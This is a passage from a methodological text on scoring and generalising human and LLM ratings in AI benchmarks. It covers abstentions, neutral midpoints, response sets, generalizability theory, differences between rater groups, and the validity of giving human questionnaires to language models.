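The first three policies make different assumptions about what the raters would have said if they had had to choose. Let *p* be the share of the 20 non-answers that would have gone to the intended label. The accuracy is then:

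(60 + 20p) / 100

Counting non-answers as wrong sets *p* to 0, giving them half credit sets it to 0.5, and excluding them sets it to 0.75, the accuracy rate among ratings with a definite answer.

This assumption is sometimes unnecessary. If the designers want to know whether people recognise the replies as empathetic, someone who answers "neither" has not recognised the empathy, so it is correct to count the midpoint as wrong, whatever that person would have said if made to choose a side.

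Half credit for non-answers makes sense only with two options, where a random guess is right half the time. With four categories, the equivalent is a quarter credit, which would reduce the accuracy of a set with 60 matching ratings, 20 opposing ratings and 20 non-answers from 70% to 65%. Half credit also fails to distinguish undecided raters from divided ones, because accuracy equals 50% plus half of (M − O) / T, where M is the number of matching ratings, O the number of opposing ratings and T the total, including non-answers. A set with 70 matching ratings, 30 opposing ratings and no non-answers would therefore also score 70%.

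### How the policy can reverse a ranking

Suppose the designers collect another 100 ratings for a second set of replies (set B) to find out whether its intended labels are clearer than those in the original set (set A).

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | 60 | 68 |
| Opposing | 20 | 28 |
| Midpoints | 15 | 3 |
| Abstentions | 5 | 1 |
| Non-answers counted as wrong | 60% | 68% |
| Non-answers excluded | 75% | 71% |
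| Half credit | 70% | 70% |
| Bounds | 60–80% | 68–72% |

Set B scores eight points higher than set A if non-answers count as wrong, but four points lower if the designers exclude them. The two sets tie if each non-answer gets half credit. If the same share of non-answers in both sets would go to the intended label, the lead passes from set B to set A once that share exceeds one half.

The bounds for set B lie entirely within those for set A, so we can't tell from the ratings alone which set is clearer. The same reversal can happen when the 100 responses come from two language models and a non-answer is a refusal to choose. Designers who decide how to score non-answers after seeing the results could therefore choose which model ranks higher.

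### When hard items draw more non-answers

Excluding non-answers does little harm if they occur at random. But people are more likely to abstain on hard items, so excluding non-answers removes more of the hard ratings than of the easy ones. Suppose half of the ratings in set A are for easy replies and half are for hard ones.

| | Matching | Opposing | Non-answers | Accuracy without non-answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
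| Easy replies | 42 | 6 | 2 | 88% |
| Hard replies | 18 | 14 | 18 | 56% |
| All replies | 60 | 20 | 20 | 75% |

Hard replies received half of the ratings but only 32 of the 80 that count towards accuracy, so the overall figure gives more weight to easy replies. Weighting both groups equally lowers it from 75% to 72%. Even 72% may be too high, because raters who abstained on a hard reply might have been less accurate than those who answered. If they had guessed at random, the overall accuracy would be 70%.

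*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) shows this pattern in real ratings. Five language models wrote free-text answers to 3,800 medical questions. Ten physicians marked the answers correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to judge. They also rated each question as easy, medium or hard. All ten rated a core of 200 questions, and two rated each of the others. If those two did not produce a majority, a tenth physician also rated the question.

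Physicians abstained most often on the questions where the models did worst. Across four groups of questions, from easiest to hardest, the median physician abstained on 2.7%, 4.7%, 6.0% and 13.7% of answers. The accuracy of the best of the five models fell from 76% in the easiest group to 47% in the hardest.

Physicians' abstention rates varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 7% to 41% in the hardest group of questions. The physicians also agreed very little about difficulty (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.208). The link between difficulty and abstention may partly reflect physicians' limited knowledge of some specialties, which can lead them both to call a question hard and to abstain from judging the answers. However, the models were also less accurate in the hardest group, which suggests that those questions really were harder.

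The effect on the final scores was small. Philipp and colleagues removed abstentions before taking a majority vote, then excluded the 374 of 19,000 answers (2%) that still had no majority. The best model scored 66.0%. Counting its excluded answers as all wrong or all right would give about 64.6% or 66.7%. The range is wider for the hardest group, from 44% to 51%, because 12 of its 160 answers had no majority.

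Coverage was high because physicians provided additional ratings, not because of a scoring formula. Among the questions that began with two raters, 2,770 answers had no majority at first, and an extra physician's rating settled 2,537 of them. Adding a rater is expensive, but it reduces the need to make assumptions about missing judgements.

### The neutral votes in STAR

In STAR, 7% of the human responses were neutral. Taubenfeld and colleagues counted each neutral response as half a vote for each action and excluded the very few "not applicable" responses. They report that leaving out the neutral responses did not change any of their main conclusions.

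We would expect this from the arithmetic. Counting neutral votes as half pulls the human rate towards 50%, but only 7% of votes are neutral, which is too few to pull it far. If 80% of the people who chose an action preferred the empathetic one, including the neutral votes would lower the rate to 78%.

The policy on neutral votes can matter more for individual dilemmas, since each has only ten raters. Suppose six prefer the empathetic action, one prefers the detached action and three are neutral. The human rate is 75% if each neutral vote counts as half a vote for each action, and 86% if neutral votes are excluded. STAR treats a dilemma as having a human consensus when the rate reaches 80%, so this one would qualify only if neutral votes were excluded. If neutral votes were distributed at random, about 3% of dilemmas would have three or more. The share could be higher if neutral votes cluster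 on the most balanced dilemmas, which seems likely.

Half votes are reasonable here because the raters were stating a preference, and "about the same" is a natural way to say that neither action is better. They would be harder to defend in STAR's earlier check of whether each dilemma fits its questionnaire statement. If a rater can't tell which action supports the statement, the dilemma has a problem, and counting that answer as half a vote would hide it.

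### Removing the midpoint

Designers could avoid the scoring problem by making everyone take a side. In a survey study, Kankaraš and Capecchi gave 2,970 people 12 personality scales, randomly assigning them to a five-point version with a midpoint or a four-point version without one. Average reliability (Cronbach's alpha, which reflects how consistently people answer related questions) was 0.83 with the midpoint and 0.82 without it.

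A single underlying factor explained 39.3% of the variation in answers with the midpoint and 36.4% without it, which suggests that offering the midpoint helps slightly. However, the five-point scale also had an extra option, so the benefit may come from finer distinctions rather than from having a neutral option.

In a second experiment, 1,606 people answered the same questions with and without a midpoint. More than 90% of those who had chosen the midpoint chose plain "agree" or "disagree" without it, and the rest chose one of the strong options. Kankaraš and Capecchi conclude that most people had used the midpoint to express a middle position. This evidence seems fairly weak, because someone who chose the midpoint to save effort would probably also choose a mild answer.

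They also found signs that a minority chose the midpoint to avoid answering. Midpoint answers were noisiest on the honesty and agreeableness scales, which ask about things like lying, stealing and treating people with respect. Crowdworkers who judge whether a reply is offensive may be similarly reluctant to answer, though they are judging someone else's words rather than describing their own behaviour.

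In the second experiment, when most answers on a scale leaned one way, people who had chosen the midpoint tended to lean the same way once they had to choose, rather than splitting evenly as half credit assumes. In set A, definite answers favour "empathetic" by three to one, so the same tendency would put forced-choice accuracy above 70%.

*Examining the Inclusion of Neutral Response Categories* (Mariano, Phillips and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised survey of teachers about school climate. The study used item response theory, a family of statistical models that relate each answer to a person's position on an underlying attitude. According to a summary of the experiment, *Should Survey Likert Scales Include Neutral Response Categories?* (2024), a well-defined group of teachers preferred the neutral option on nearly two-thirds of the items. This group varied from item to item, even within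 a scale.

Mariano and colleagues therefore recommend offering a neutral option on new scales, and reconsidering this only if a large enough sample shows that people don't use it. They warn that omitting the option can lead to wrong conclusions, particularly about single items. This is relevant to benchmarks such as STAR, which calculate a human rate for every dilemma.

*Position* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) describes a similar dispute over offering a "don't know" option. Some survey researchers think it invites people to satisfice, or settle for an acceptable answer to save effort. Others think that having no opinion is a valid response, and that forcing people to invent one makes the data worse.

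Eckman and colleagues describe a labelling experiment in which half of the labellers could choose "don't know". Fewer than 3% did, and the overall distribution of labels did not change. In another study, labellers marked themselves as uncertain more often for some genres of text, and a model also performed poorly on those genres. These results suggest that an abstention option can be informative without tempting many people to avoid work, but this might not hold in a longer or worse-paid task.

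Forced choice is most useful when designers need a direction and have good reason to think that every item has one. Its main drawback is that weak leanings, guesses and firm judgements all look the same in the data. Designers can avoid this by asking people who chose the midpoint which way they lean. In set A, if 9 of the 15 leaned towards "empathetic", the accuracy excluding abstentions would be 69 / 95, or 73%, and the designers would still know that those nine ratings were weaker than the other 60.

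### When more than one rating is reasonable

A rater may also hesitate because two answers seem right. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, examine how this affects tests of automated judges. The final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, calls the problem rating indeterminacy and recommends replacing forced choice with response sets, in which raters select every option they consider reasonable.

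Suppose 100 people judge whether a reply is toxic. Of these, 40 find only "yes" reasonable, 30 find only "no" reasonable, and 30 find either answer reasonable. If each person gives a response set, marking every answer they find reasonable, 70 include "yes". If each must choose one answer, and the 30 who accept either pick "no" two times in three, 50 say "yes". But a population in which 50 people accept only "yes" and 50 accept only "no" would produce the same forced-choice result.

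Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced-choice ratings reveal a rater's response set (all the answers the rater considers reasonable) only if raters have a separate option for each possible set. For a yes-or-no question, adding "maybe" is enough if raters always choose it when they consider both answers reasonable. If "maybe" can also mean "I don't know", the ratings are ambiguous again.

In simulations, one rating per item in which the rater marked every option they found reasonable (a response set) worked about as well for selecting automated judges as three forced-choice ratings per item. Forced choice also underestimated how common a property such as toxicity is. That result partly follows from the definition, since a response set counts everyone who finds "toxic" reasonable, including people who would choose "not toxic" if they had to pick one.

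Guerdan and colleagues then analysed Civil Comments, a large collection of online comments with toxicity ratings. The available data combine "not toxic" and "hard to say" in one category, so a definite answer and an abstention cannot be told apart. They tried several assumptions about how many raters in this category would also have accepted "toxic".

If none would have, Claude Sonnet 3.5 agreed with people on whether to allow or block a comment in 61% of cases, and Mistral Small did so in 6%. If 30% would have, the figures were 55% for Sonnet and 84% for Mistral Small. The usual method, which picks the judge that best matches the majority label, chose Sonnet both times. Under the second assumption, Sonnet's agreement rate was about 34% lower than that of the best available judge.

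Nobody measured how many people would have accepted both labels, so this case shows how sensitive the ranking is but doesn't establish which judge was better. The final version covers 11 rating tasks and nine models, and finds that forced-choice validation can select judges up to 31% worse than those selected by the response-set method, though the typical loss may be much smaller.

Response sets also have practical problems. Eckman and colleagues report that people answering a "select all that apply" question often pick the first one or two reasonable options and stop thinking about the rest. Separate yes-or-no questions work better, although some people tend to say "yes" regardless of the content. In an experiment on hate speech and offensive language, asking about each on its own screen produced more of both labels than asking about them together, and models trained on the separately collected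 labels did better on several measures. It therefore seems best to ask separately whether "empathetic" and "detached" are defensible.

### Models that hedge

A chatbot can avoid taking a side in an advice dilemma by saying that both actions have merits. Taubenfeld and colleagues told the models in STAR to pick a side because they wanted to study the advice models give when a user insists on a clear recommendation.

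This instruction greatly affects what the scores mean. If models could hedge and each hedge counted as half a vote, a model that always hedged would have a rate of 50% on every dilemma. It would match people perfectly on the most evenly divided dilemmas, where STAR found the largest gaps, without ever giving a recommendation. If hedges counted as votes against the trait, the same model would look consistently detached. Keeping hedges as a separate category avoids both misreadings.

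People in STAR could choose "about the same", whereas models had to pick a side, so the two groups did not answer quite the same question. Only 7% of people's votes were neutral, so this difference can explain little of the gap in how varied the answers were. However, the results describe what models recommend when told to pick a side, not how often they would make a recommendation without that instruction.

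Models that act as raters seem to abstain less than people do. Philipp and colleagues gave nine language models the same options as the physicians. Seven abstained on no more than 0.51% of answers, including two, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, that never abstained in 19,000 ratings. The two smallest models abstained most. Gemma 3 4B abstained on 6.4% of answers overall, rising from 5.3% on the easiest questions to 7.5% on the hardest. Qwen3-4B abstained on 4.2%, and did so slightly less often on the hardest questions than on the easiest. GPT-5 Nano's rate also rose with difficulty, but only from 0.08% to 1.38%.

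A low abstention rate is not necessarily a fault. The physicians abstained when a question fell outside their expertise, and a language model may contain some information about every specialty. But Gemini 3 Flash disagreed with the physicians' consensus on about 12% of the answers in the core set and never indicated doubt. Each model was prompted to act as an expert medical evaluator, which may have reduced abstentions.

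Abstentions also complicate comparisons between models and people. Philipp and colleagues excluded abstentions when they measured agreement with the consensus, so physicians could leave out the answers they found hardest to judge. Gemini 3 Flash judged every answer, so it didn't have this advantage. To compare them fairly, researchers could measure the model's agreement with the consensus on only the answers each physician judged.

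Removing the option to abstain doesn't remove the uncertainty. In *Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024), 20 language models compared pairs of replies to emotional dilemmas. The models had to say which reply was better and by how much, and could not choose a tie. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the preferred reply changed. The average model was consistent in only 49% of pairs, so about half of its forced choices became ties anyway. Such a tie may reflect a preference for whichever reply came first, so it is weak evidence that the replies are equally good.

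### People who leave the task

A crowdworker who quits a task partway through also leaves some items unjudged. This abstention is hidden, because designers usually recruit someone else to judge those items and the final dataset looks complete.

*In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023), a doctoral thesis on crowdsourced fact-checking, reports how often this happened. American crowdworkers judged the truthfulness of 11 statements and had to find a web page to support each judgement. Different workers used scales with three, six or about 100 points.

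| Scale | Completed | Abandoned | Failed quality checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 35% | 53% | 12% |
| 6 points | 33% | 52% | 14% |
| 100 points | 25% | 53% | 22% |

The finest scale had the lowest completion rate because more workers failed the quality checks. Of the workers who did not abandon the task, about 26% failed with the three-point scale and 47% with the 100-point scale. Soprano suggests that workers may have been less comfortable with the finest scale, but the scale made almost no difference to how many abandoned the task.

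One check required workers to score an obviously true statement higher than an obviously false one. Someone who answered both at random would pass 33% of the time on the three-point scale and about 50% of the time on the 100-point scale, where ties are rare. Because the check was easier to pass by luck on the 100-point scale, the higher failure rate there is more surprising. Workers may have found that scale confusing or taken less care with it, but the completion figures aren't enough to tell which.

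Workers who stay may differ from those who leave. Suppose 35% of workers completed the three-point task and passed the checks, and 75% of their ratings match the intended label. If the other 65% had also finished and passed, accuracy across all workers could be anywhere from 26% to 91%, depending on how many of the added ratings matched. This range is too wide to use as a score, but it shows how much designers assume when they treat the workers who finished as typical of everyone who started.

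If many people leave the task at the same item, designers should treat those departures like abstentions and look for something confusing or upsetting in that item. If departures are spread evenly, the task may be too long or pay too little.

### Choosing a policy and reporting it

The three views of what makes ratings good enough lead to different treatments of the 20 non-answers in set A. A designer who relies on agreement would probably exclude the five "can't tell" ratings, because those raters made no judgement to compare with others'. The 15 "neither" ratings are judgements, so they would stay and count as disagreement with "empathetic". This rule is workable, but it may overstate agreement if raters abstain on the items most likely to divide them.

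Someone who treats rating as measurement would want to know why raters chose each option before scoring it. If the instructions define "neither" as the absence of both qualities, a "neither" rating should count as wrong for a reply that was meant to be empathetic. If raters chose "neither" because the instructions were ambiguous or the item lacked necessary information, the designers should fix the problem and collect new ratings, because no scoring formula can fix it.

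Those who see disagreement as information would keep all four categories and compare the human distribution of 60%, 20%, 15% and 5% with a model's distribution, including how often the model hedges. This approach records people's preferences most faithfully. It is less helpful for deciding whether to keep an item, because the designers still need a rule for how many non-answers are too many.

When checking items, it seems safest to count midpoint answers as failures and investigate abstentions. When recording preferences, it is better to keep neutral answers separate and count them as half votes only when a single number is necessary. In both cases, designers should choose the policy before they see the results.

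Readers can recompute a score under another policy if the paper reports:

- the exact question and answer options, including whether raters could choose a midpoint or abstain
- the number of matching, opposing, midpoint and abstaining responses for each item
- the chosen formula, its coverage and the bounds
- coverage for each category and level of difficulty
- how many people started, left, or failed a quality check, and at which item they left

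If a paper reports only "75% accuracy", readers can't recover the other figures for set A. If it adds "80% coverage of 100 ratings", they can work out that 60 ratings matched and 20 did not, and calculate the bounds. They still can't give half credit to midpoints alone, because they don't know how many of the remaining 20 were midpoints. Without counts for each item, they also can't tell whether the missing ratings came mostly from the hard replies.

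## Do ratings hold for other raters, items and settings?

Even when a benchmark has clear categories, neutral options and a sensible scoring rule, its ratings come from particular people who judged particular items. A claim such as "this chatbot gives less empathetic advice than people do" assumes that the result would hold for other raters, items and settings, and each of these assumptions needs its own test.

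| Transfer | Question for the advice dilemmas | Test |
|---|---|---|
| To other raters | Would ten different people prefer the same actions? | Have a fresh pool of raters judge the same items |
| To new items | Would the model look as empathetic on other dilemmas? | Hold some items back, or have someone else write new ones for the same construct |
| To new contexts or cultures | Would the result hold for advice at work, or for raters in Nigeria? | Repeat the study in the new domain or population |
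| From people to models | Does a questionnaire that measures empathy in people measure anything similar in a chatbot? | Check whether a model's questionnaire score predicts its behaviour |

A new pool of raters would usually lean the same way on STAR's dilemmas as the original pool, but probably by a smaller margin. Taubenfeld and colleagues set a high threshold for a human consensus, eight raters in ten, partly because ten people are a noisy sample of the population. The threshold protects the direction of the result well, since an action preferred by 45% of the population would get eight or more votes from ten random raters only about 3% of the time. The strength of the consensus is less certain, because an action with 65% support would reach eight votes about 26% of the time.

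### Generalizability theory

Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out generalizability theory in a 1972 book. A G (generalizability) study estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from each source, such as raters or items. A D (decision) study then uses those estimates to predict the reliability of untried designs.

Suppose five crowdworkers rate the same 200 chatbot replies for empathy. Each rating depends on how empathetic raters in general find the reply, how generous the rater is, and everything else, such as the rater's particular reaction to that reply or a lapse of attention. The variances of these three parts are the item, rater and residual variances.

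The designers calculate the residual variance, which is the variation left after removing the differences between replies' averages and between raters' averages. Suppose it is 0.50, and the variance of the 200 reply averages is also 0.50. Averaging over five raters leaves a fifth of the residual variance, 0.10, in those averages, so the item variance is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. Similar reasoning with the raters' averages gives a rater variance of, say, 0.10.

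If the designers only want to rank the replies, the reliability of an average over n raters is:

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.50/n)

This leaves out the rater variance, because a generous rater who scores every reply half a point higher doesn't change their order. But generosity matters when the score itself has a meaning, for instance if a benchmark keeps only replies that average at least 4 out of 5. The coefficient for absolute scores is therefore lower:

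0.40 / (0.40 + (0.10 + 0.50)/n)

| Raters per reply | Ranking replies | Absolute scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

*Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, calls the first the generalizability coefficient and the second the index of dependability. A generalizability coefficient of 0.80 means that if another five raters from the same population scored the same replies, their averages would correlate at about 0.80 with the original averages.

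On crowd platforms, the lower figure often applies to rankings too. Different workers usually rate different replies, so one reply can rank above another only because its raters were more generous.

The coefficients also depend on which replies are rated. If the designers remove the warmest and coldest replies and the item variance falls to 0.20, the coefficient for five equally careful raters is only 0.67. A high coefficient on a set with many obvious cases is therefore weak evidence of how well the same raters would distinguish subtler ones.

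The difference between ranking and absolute scores can be large. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, made 880 automated raters by combining 11 language models with various prompts and scoring methods. The raters scored 189 interviews for symptoms of depression. When they added up scores for individual symptoms, the choice of model explained 30.0% of the variance, while stable differences between the people interviewed explained 10.5%.

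Many of these raters ranked people reasonably well but disagreed about how high the scores should be. Two randomly chosen raters that met a standard for ranking accuracy disagreed in 40% of cases about whether to flag a person for depression. When Lin made each rater in a similar group flag the same number of people, disagreement fell to 18%. If a benchmark has a fixed pass mark, raters that differ in generosity can likewise disagree about what passes.

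### When the benchmark compares models

The calculation changes when a benchmark compares models. Differences between items are no longer what the designers want to detect, and if every model faces the same items, an item that is hard for all of them doesn't affect the ranking. The error comes from items that suit some models better than others (model-by-item variance) and from raters who favour some models (model-by-rater variance). The coefficient for ranking models is:

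model variance / (model variance + model-by-item variance / items + model-by-rater variance / raters + residual variance / (items × raters))

Suppose the four variances are 0.04, 0.20, 0.02 and 0.50, in the order of the formula.

| | 1 rater | 5 raters | Unlimited raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 items | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| 100 items | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Unlimited items | 0.67 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

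With ten items, even unlimited raters can't raise the coefficient above 0.67. They would establish exactly how well each model did on those ten items, but a different model might do better on another ten. The same limit applies to a single rater, however many items there are, because that rater may have unusual preferences among the models.

The formula also assumes that the items are a random sample of everything the construct covers. If all the dilemmas are about students and exams, adding a thousand more like them will show more precisely how models advise students, but the result may still not hold for nurses or divorcing couples.

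*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) provides real figures from a language exam, where students are rated instead of models. Thirty learners of Chinese each wrote two stories and two emails. Two trained human raters and seven language models scored all 120 texts from 0 to 6.

The variance in human ratings of the emails was 0.504 for differences between students, 0.297 for students doing better on one email task than the other, 0.054 for raters favouring particular students, and 0.088 for the residual. The reliability of one rater's score for one email is therefore 0.504 divided by the total of 0.943, or 0.53. Unlimited raters would remove the last two terms and raise this to 0.63. One rater reading two emails from each student would raise it to 0.67, so adding a second email improves reliability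 more than adding any number of raters.

The usual check in such exams is the correlation between two raters' scores for the same text. For the emails the correlation is 0.85, which makes the scores look much more reliable than 0.53 suggests. In the higher figure, a student's good or bad luck with a particular task counts as part of their ability. Benchmark papers that report only agreement on a fixed set of items have the same problem if readers want to know how models would do on other items.

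With two tasks of each type and two raters, the coefficient was 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for language models. A single human rater would have needed four tasks of each type to reach 0.80, and a third rater added little. These estimates are rough because the study had only 30 students and two human raters. Its newest models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also well out of date.

In other benchmarks, raters are the main limitation. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) re-examined their own benchmark, in which eight models summed up a sentence's emotion in one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers rated every model on the same 290 sentences. Using a standard test, which treats the sentences as the sample, the researchers found significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of models. They found none when they treated the raters as the sample.

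The raters preferred different models. Leaving out one rater changed the winner in two of the three cases, and Claude 3 Haiku could finish anywhere from first to last. Raters also differed in how much they rewarded length. One gave clearly higher scores to answers with more emojis, one gave slightly higher scores, and the third did not. A test with three raters can easily miss real differences between models, so these results are better evidence that the ranking was unreliable than that the models were equally good.

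Sadab and Sakhawat put the coefficient at 0.34 and calculate that reaching 0.80 would take 27 raters, and that with only three raters, no number of sentences would be enough. Even 27 looks too low, because they appear to treat the whole spread of the models' average scores as real differences between the models. The raters' disagreement about which models are better should by itself produce an even larger spread. The standard estimate of the variance between models would then be negative. Researchers usually set negative estimates to zero, and then no number of raters would reach 0.80.

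### Why more items can make error bars misleading

A confidence interval that accounts only for the number of items gets narrower as a benchmark grows, whether or not the raters are typical. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examines this problem with language models as judges. Across 141 items from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, the choice among three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall score. Judges' disagreements about particular items accounted for another 16.7%, and the wording of the judges' prompt by itself accounted for less than 0.5%.

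Messing then simulated samples of different sizes from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of chatbot replies. The target was the average over a panel of three judges and five prompts. With one judge and one prompt, the 95% intervals had reasonable coverage for samples of 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the target only 78% of the time because they had narrowed around one judge's opinion. This shows how badly one judge can represent the panel, but the simulation did not test whether the panel was right.

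The best way to spend a budget depends on what contributes most to the variance. On AILuminate, using three judges and three prompts cost nine times as much as using one of each and reduced the standard error by 49%. Using five prompts and repeating each judgement eight times cost 120 times as much and reduced it by only another 5%. In a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key, differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance, so adding questions was better.

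Messing recommends a small pilot study to find this out. For a crowdsourced benchmark, ten workers could rate the same 50 replies from several models before the designers decide how many workers and items to pay for. The pilot would not show whether the items cover the construct. Messing's example is a toxicity benchmark that contains no coded hate speech, so its scores could be very precise but incomplete.

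### Differences between groups of raters

The formulas above treat raters as random draws from one population. If a population contains groups that read items differently, recruiting more people in the same proportions doesn't help. For example, if four-fifths of raters give a reply 4 out of 5 for empathy and the rest give it 2, the average will settle at 3.6 however many people take part, which is neither group's rating.

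To find such differences, designers need a standard for comparing groups. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, show how much the results depend on that standard. In one of their two datasets, crowd raters grouped by ethnicity, age and gender scored AI-generated images from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). Trained raters, who followed written guidelines, labelled the same images safe or unsafe.

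The researchers used two checks to measure how well each group's scores responded to severity. First, they checked whether images were more likely to be unsafe at each higher step of the scale. If 40% of the images were unsafe whether a group gave them a 1, a 2 or a 3, those steps would carry no information about the trained raters' standard. Second, they checked whether an unsafe image usually got a higher score than a safe one.

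Compared with the trained raters, groups of Latinx and East Asian raters did worst on the first measure but about as well as other groups on the second. Groups of Black raters did worst on both measures when the comparison was with the rest of the crowd instead. Each group's ratings were the same in both comparisons.

A group that notices harms other people overlook will seem unresponsive if those people set the standard. The measures therefore can't distinguish a careless group from a perceptive one, and Mishra and colleagues warn against using them to exclude groups, but suggest selecting the most responsive raters within each group. That could improve quality, but it could also remove the members who disagree most with the standard, so designers should first read the items on which those members differ from it.

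The choice of items can also hide differences between groups. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (Aquilina, Li and Lin, 2026), 321 Prolific workers judged whether the writers of 1,198 Reddit posts were distressed and whether they wanted support. The posts came from six communities, including forums for fathers, veterans and non-binary people. In-group raters shared the community's identity and knew which forum a post came from, while out-group raters did not share it and saw only the post.

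To get enough posts about distress, the researchers used keywords and a language model to select four-fifths of the posts, and chose the rest at random. In the full set, insiders and outsiders each saw distress in 77% of posts, and there was no clear sign that the effect of being an insider varied between communities. In the 240 random posts, the effect did vary. In posts from the fathers' forum, fathers' odds of seeing distress were about seven times those of outsiders (95% interval 2.4 to 22). Outsiders thought 86% of the veterans' posts sought support, compared with 63% for veterans themselves, but this difference narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

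Aquilina and colleagues think the selected posts contained obvious cues that anyone could recognise. Other benchmarks that keep only clear items also risk selecting for obvious cues. For instance, STAR's unanimity rule may have removed dilemmas that people from different backgrounds interpret differently. If so, its national groups' similar choices on the remaining dilemmas overstate how well the method would work elsewhere.

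In-group raters matched their own community's overall judgement of distress slightly more often than outsiders did (82.3% against 80.5%). The difference could come from their shared identity or from knowing the source of the post. Insiders who had only just browsed the forum did almost as well as existing users (82.1% against 82.6%), so long experience of a forum doesn't seem to be necessary. Telling some outsiders where the posts came from would show whether context is enough, and context is much cheaper to provide than a panel of insiders.

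Designers also need enough ratings from each group. They need roughly 390 independent ratings per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference between two groups near 50%. Ratings by the same person or of the same item are not independent, so the number needed in practice is higher.

### New items and new settings

The simplest way to test whether a finding holds for new items is to set some items aside at random before looking at the results. This shows whether the finding depends on which items happened to be selected, but the held-out items still reflect the same writers' habits and blind spots. A stricter test is to give other writers the definition of the construct and see whether their items produce the same result.

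Benjamin Recht and colleagues ran such a test in 2019 by recreating the test sets of two well-known image-recognition benchmarks. Models kept their ranking on the new images, but their accuracy often differed considerably from the original. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, cite this result as evidence both for and against benchmarks. A claim that one model beats another may therefore hold on a new test set even if a claim that it scores 85% does not. Sühr and colleagues add that rankings are stable only when the models have the same training data, which is unlikely in a comparison of commercial chatbots.

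A new setting usually changes several things at once. Lin applied the automated depression raters to 86 further interviews, which an autonomous system had conducted and transcribed. The main findings held, but one of the corrections for generous raters failed. It subtracted Lin's estimate of how much each rater had over-scored people in the first set of interviews. This cut the typical share of people flagged in the second set from 51% to 23%, although 34% had reported symptoms above the threshold. Reusing cut-off scores that had flagged the right share in the first set worked better, flagging 37%. Similarly, a correction for strict crowdworkers that works for dilemmas between friends needs checking before anyone applies it to dilemmas at work.

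Comparisons between cultures have a further problem, because the same item may not measure the same thing. Psychologists say that an instrument has measurement invariance if people with the same level of a trait give the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. A simple model of an answer is:

answer to item i = α + λ × trait + noise

Each item has its own baseline α, which is how readily people endorse it regardless of their level of the trait, and its own loading λ, which is how strongly the answer depends on the trait. Suppose the item is "I tell friends when I am worried about them". If λ is 0.8 in one country and 0.1 in another, the item measures empathy in the first but barely does in the second. If only α differs, perhaps because people in one country consider such remarks intrusive, the item can still be used to rank people within each country. But anyone comparing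 the two national averages would mistake a difference in manners for a difference in empathy.

Researchers can test for invariance by estimating α and λ separately in each group and comparing them. The test requires many respondents who each answer many items, which is easier to arrange for a questionnaire than for crowd ratings of chatbot replies.

### From people to models

Sühr and colleagues compare giving a language model a human personality test to attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. They argue that nobody should interpret a model's score as a human trait without evidence that the test measures the same thing in models. The items may relate to the trait differently in models, and the trait itself, which psychologists defined from differences between people, may not be a useful way to describe models.

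A human-like questionnaire score is weak evidence that a model has the human trait being measured. Many questionnaires include reversed statements, where agreement lowers the score. If half the statements are reversed, a model that answers 4 out of 5 to everything gets 4 on the ordinary statements and 2 on the reversed ones, for an average of 3. In one large human sample, the averages for five personality traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model would look like a fairly typical person even though its answers did not depend on the statements.

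Correlations between questionnaires are not enough either. In Jung and colleagues' study of sexism, racism and morality tests, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores, as people do, and two other expected relationships also appeared. These correlations did not reveal the mismatch between scores and behaviour. The researchers tested for racial bias in behaviour by asking models to recommend neighbourhoods to people moving to a large American city. Within a model family, larger models tended to score lower on the racism questionnaire but show more racial bias in their recommendations.

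Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt questions about women or Black people may trigger safety training that a request for housing advice does not. The format may also be at fault, since reversing the answer options left only 19% of one model's answers unchanged on the sexism test. The evidence is limited because there was one behavioural task per construct and only 12 fairly small models in that part of the analysis, several from the same families.

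STAR matches questionnaire and behaviour more closely because each dilemma comes from a particular statement. Taubenfeld and colleagues asked 25 models to rate their agreement, from 1 to 7, with the versions of the statements reworded as advice, and compared the answers with what the models recommended in the corresponding dilemmas.

The study used only dilemmas on which fewer than 70% of people agreed. In a more one-sided case, the situation can outweigh a model's general tendency. For example, a model that usually recommends considering the other person's view might reasonably advise against it if that view is harmful. This mismatch would not show that the model had described itself wrongly.

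All 25 models rated themselves below 4 out of 7 for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. For each trait, a model's self-rating also often failed to predict how its advice ranked against other models' advice. The ranking result is more convincing, because the midpoint of the rating scale and a 50% rate of impulsive advice need not reflect the same level of impulsiveness. People were fairly evenly split on these dilemmas, so a cautious person might well choose the impulsive action in half of them. To judge how serious the mismatch is, we would also need to know how well people's questionnaire answers predict their own choices in the same dilemmas.

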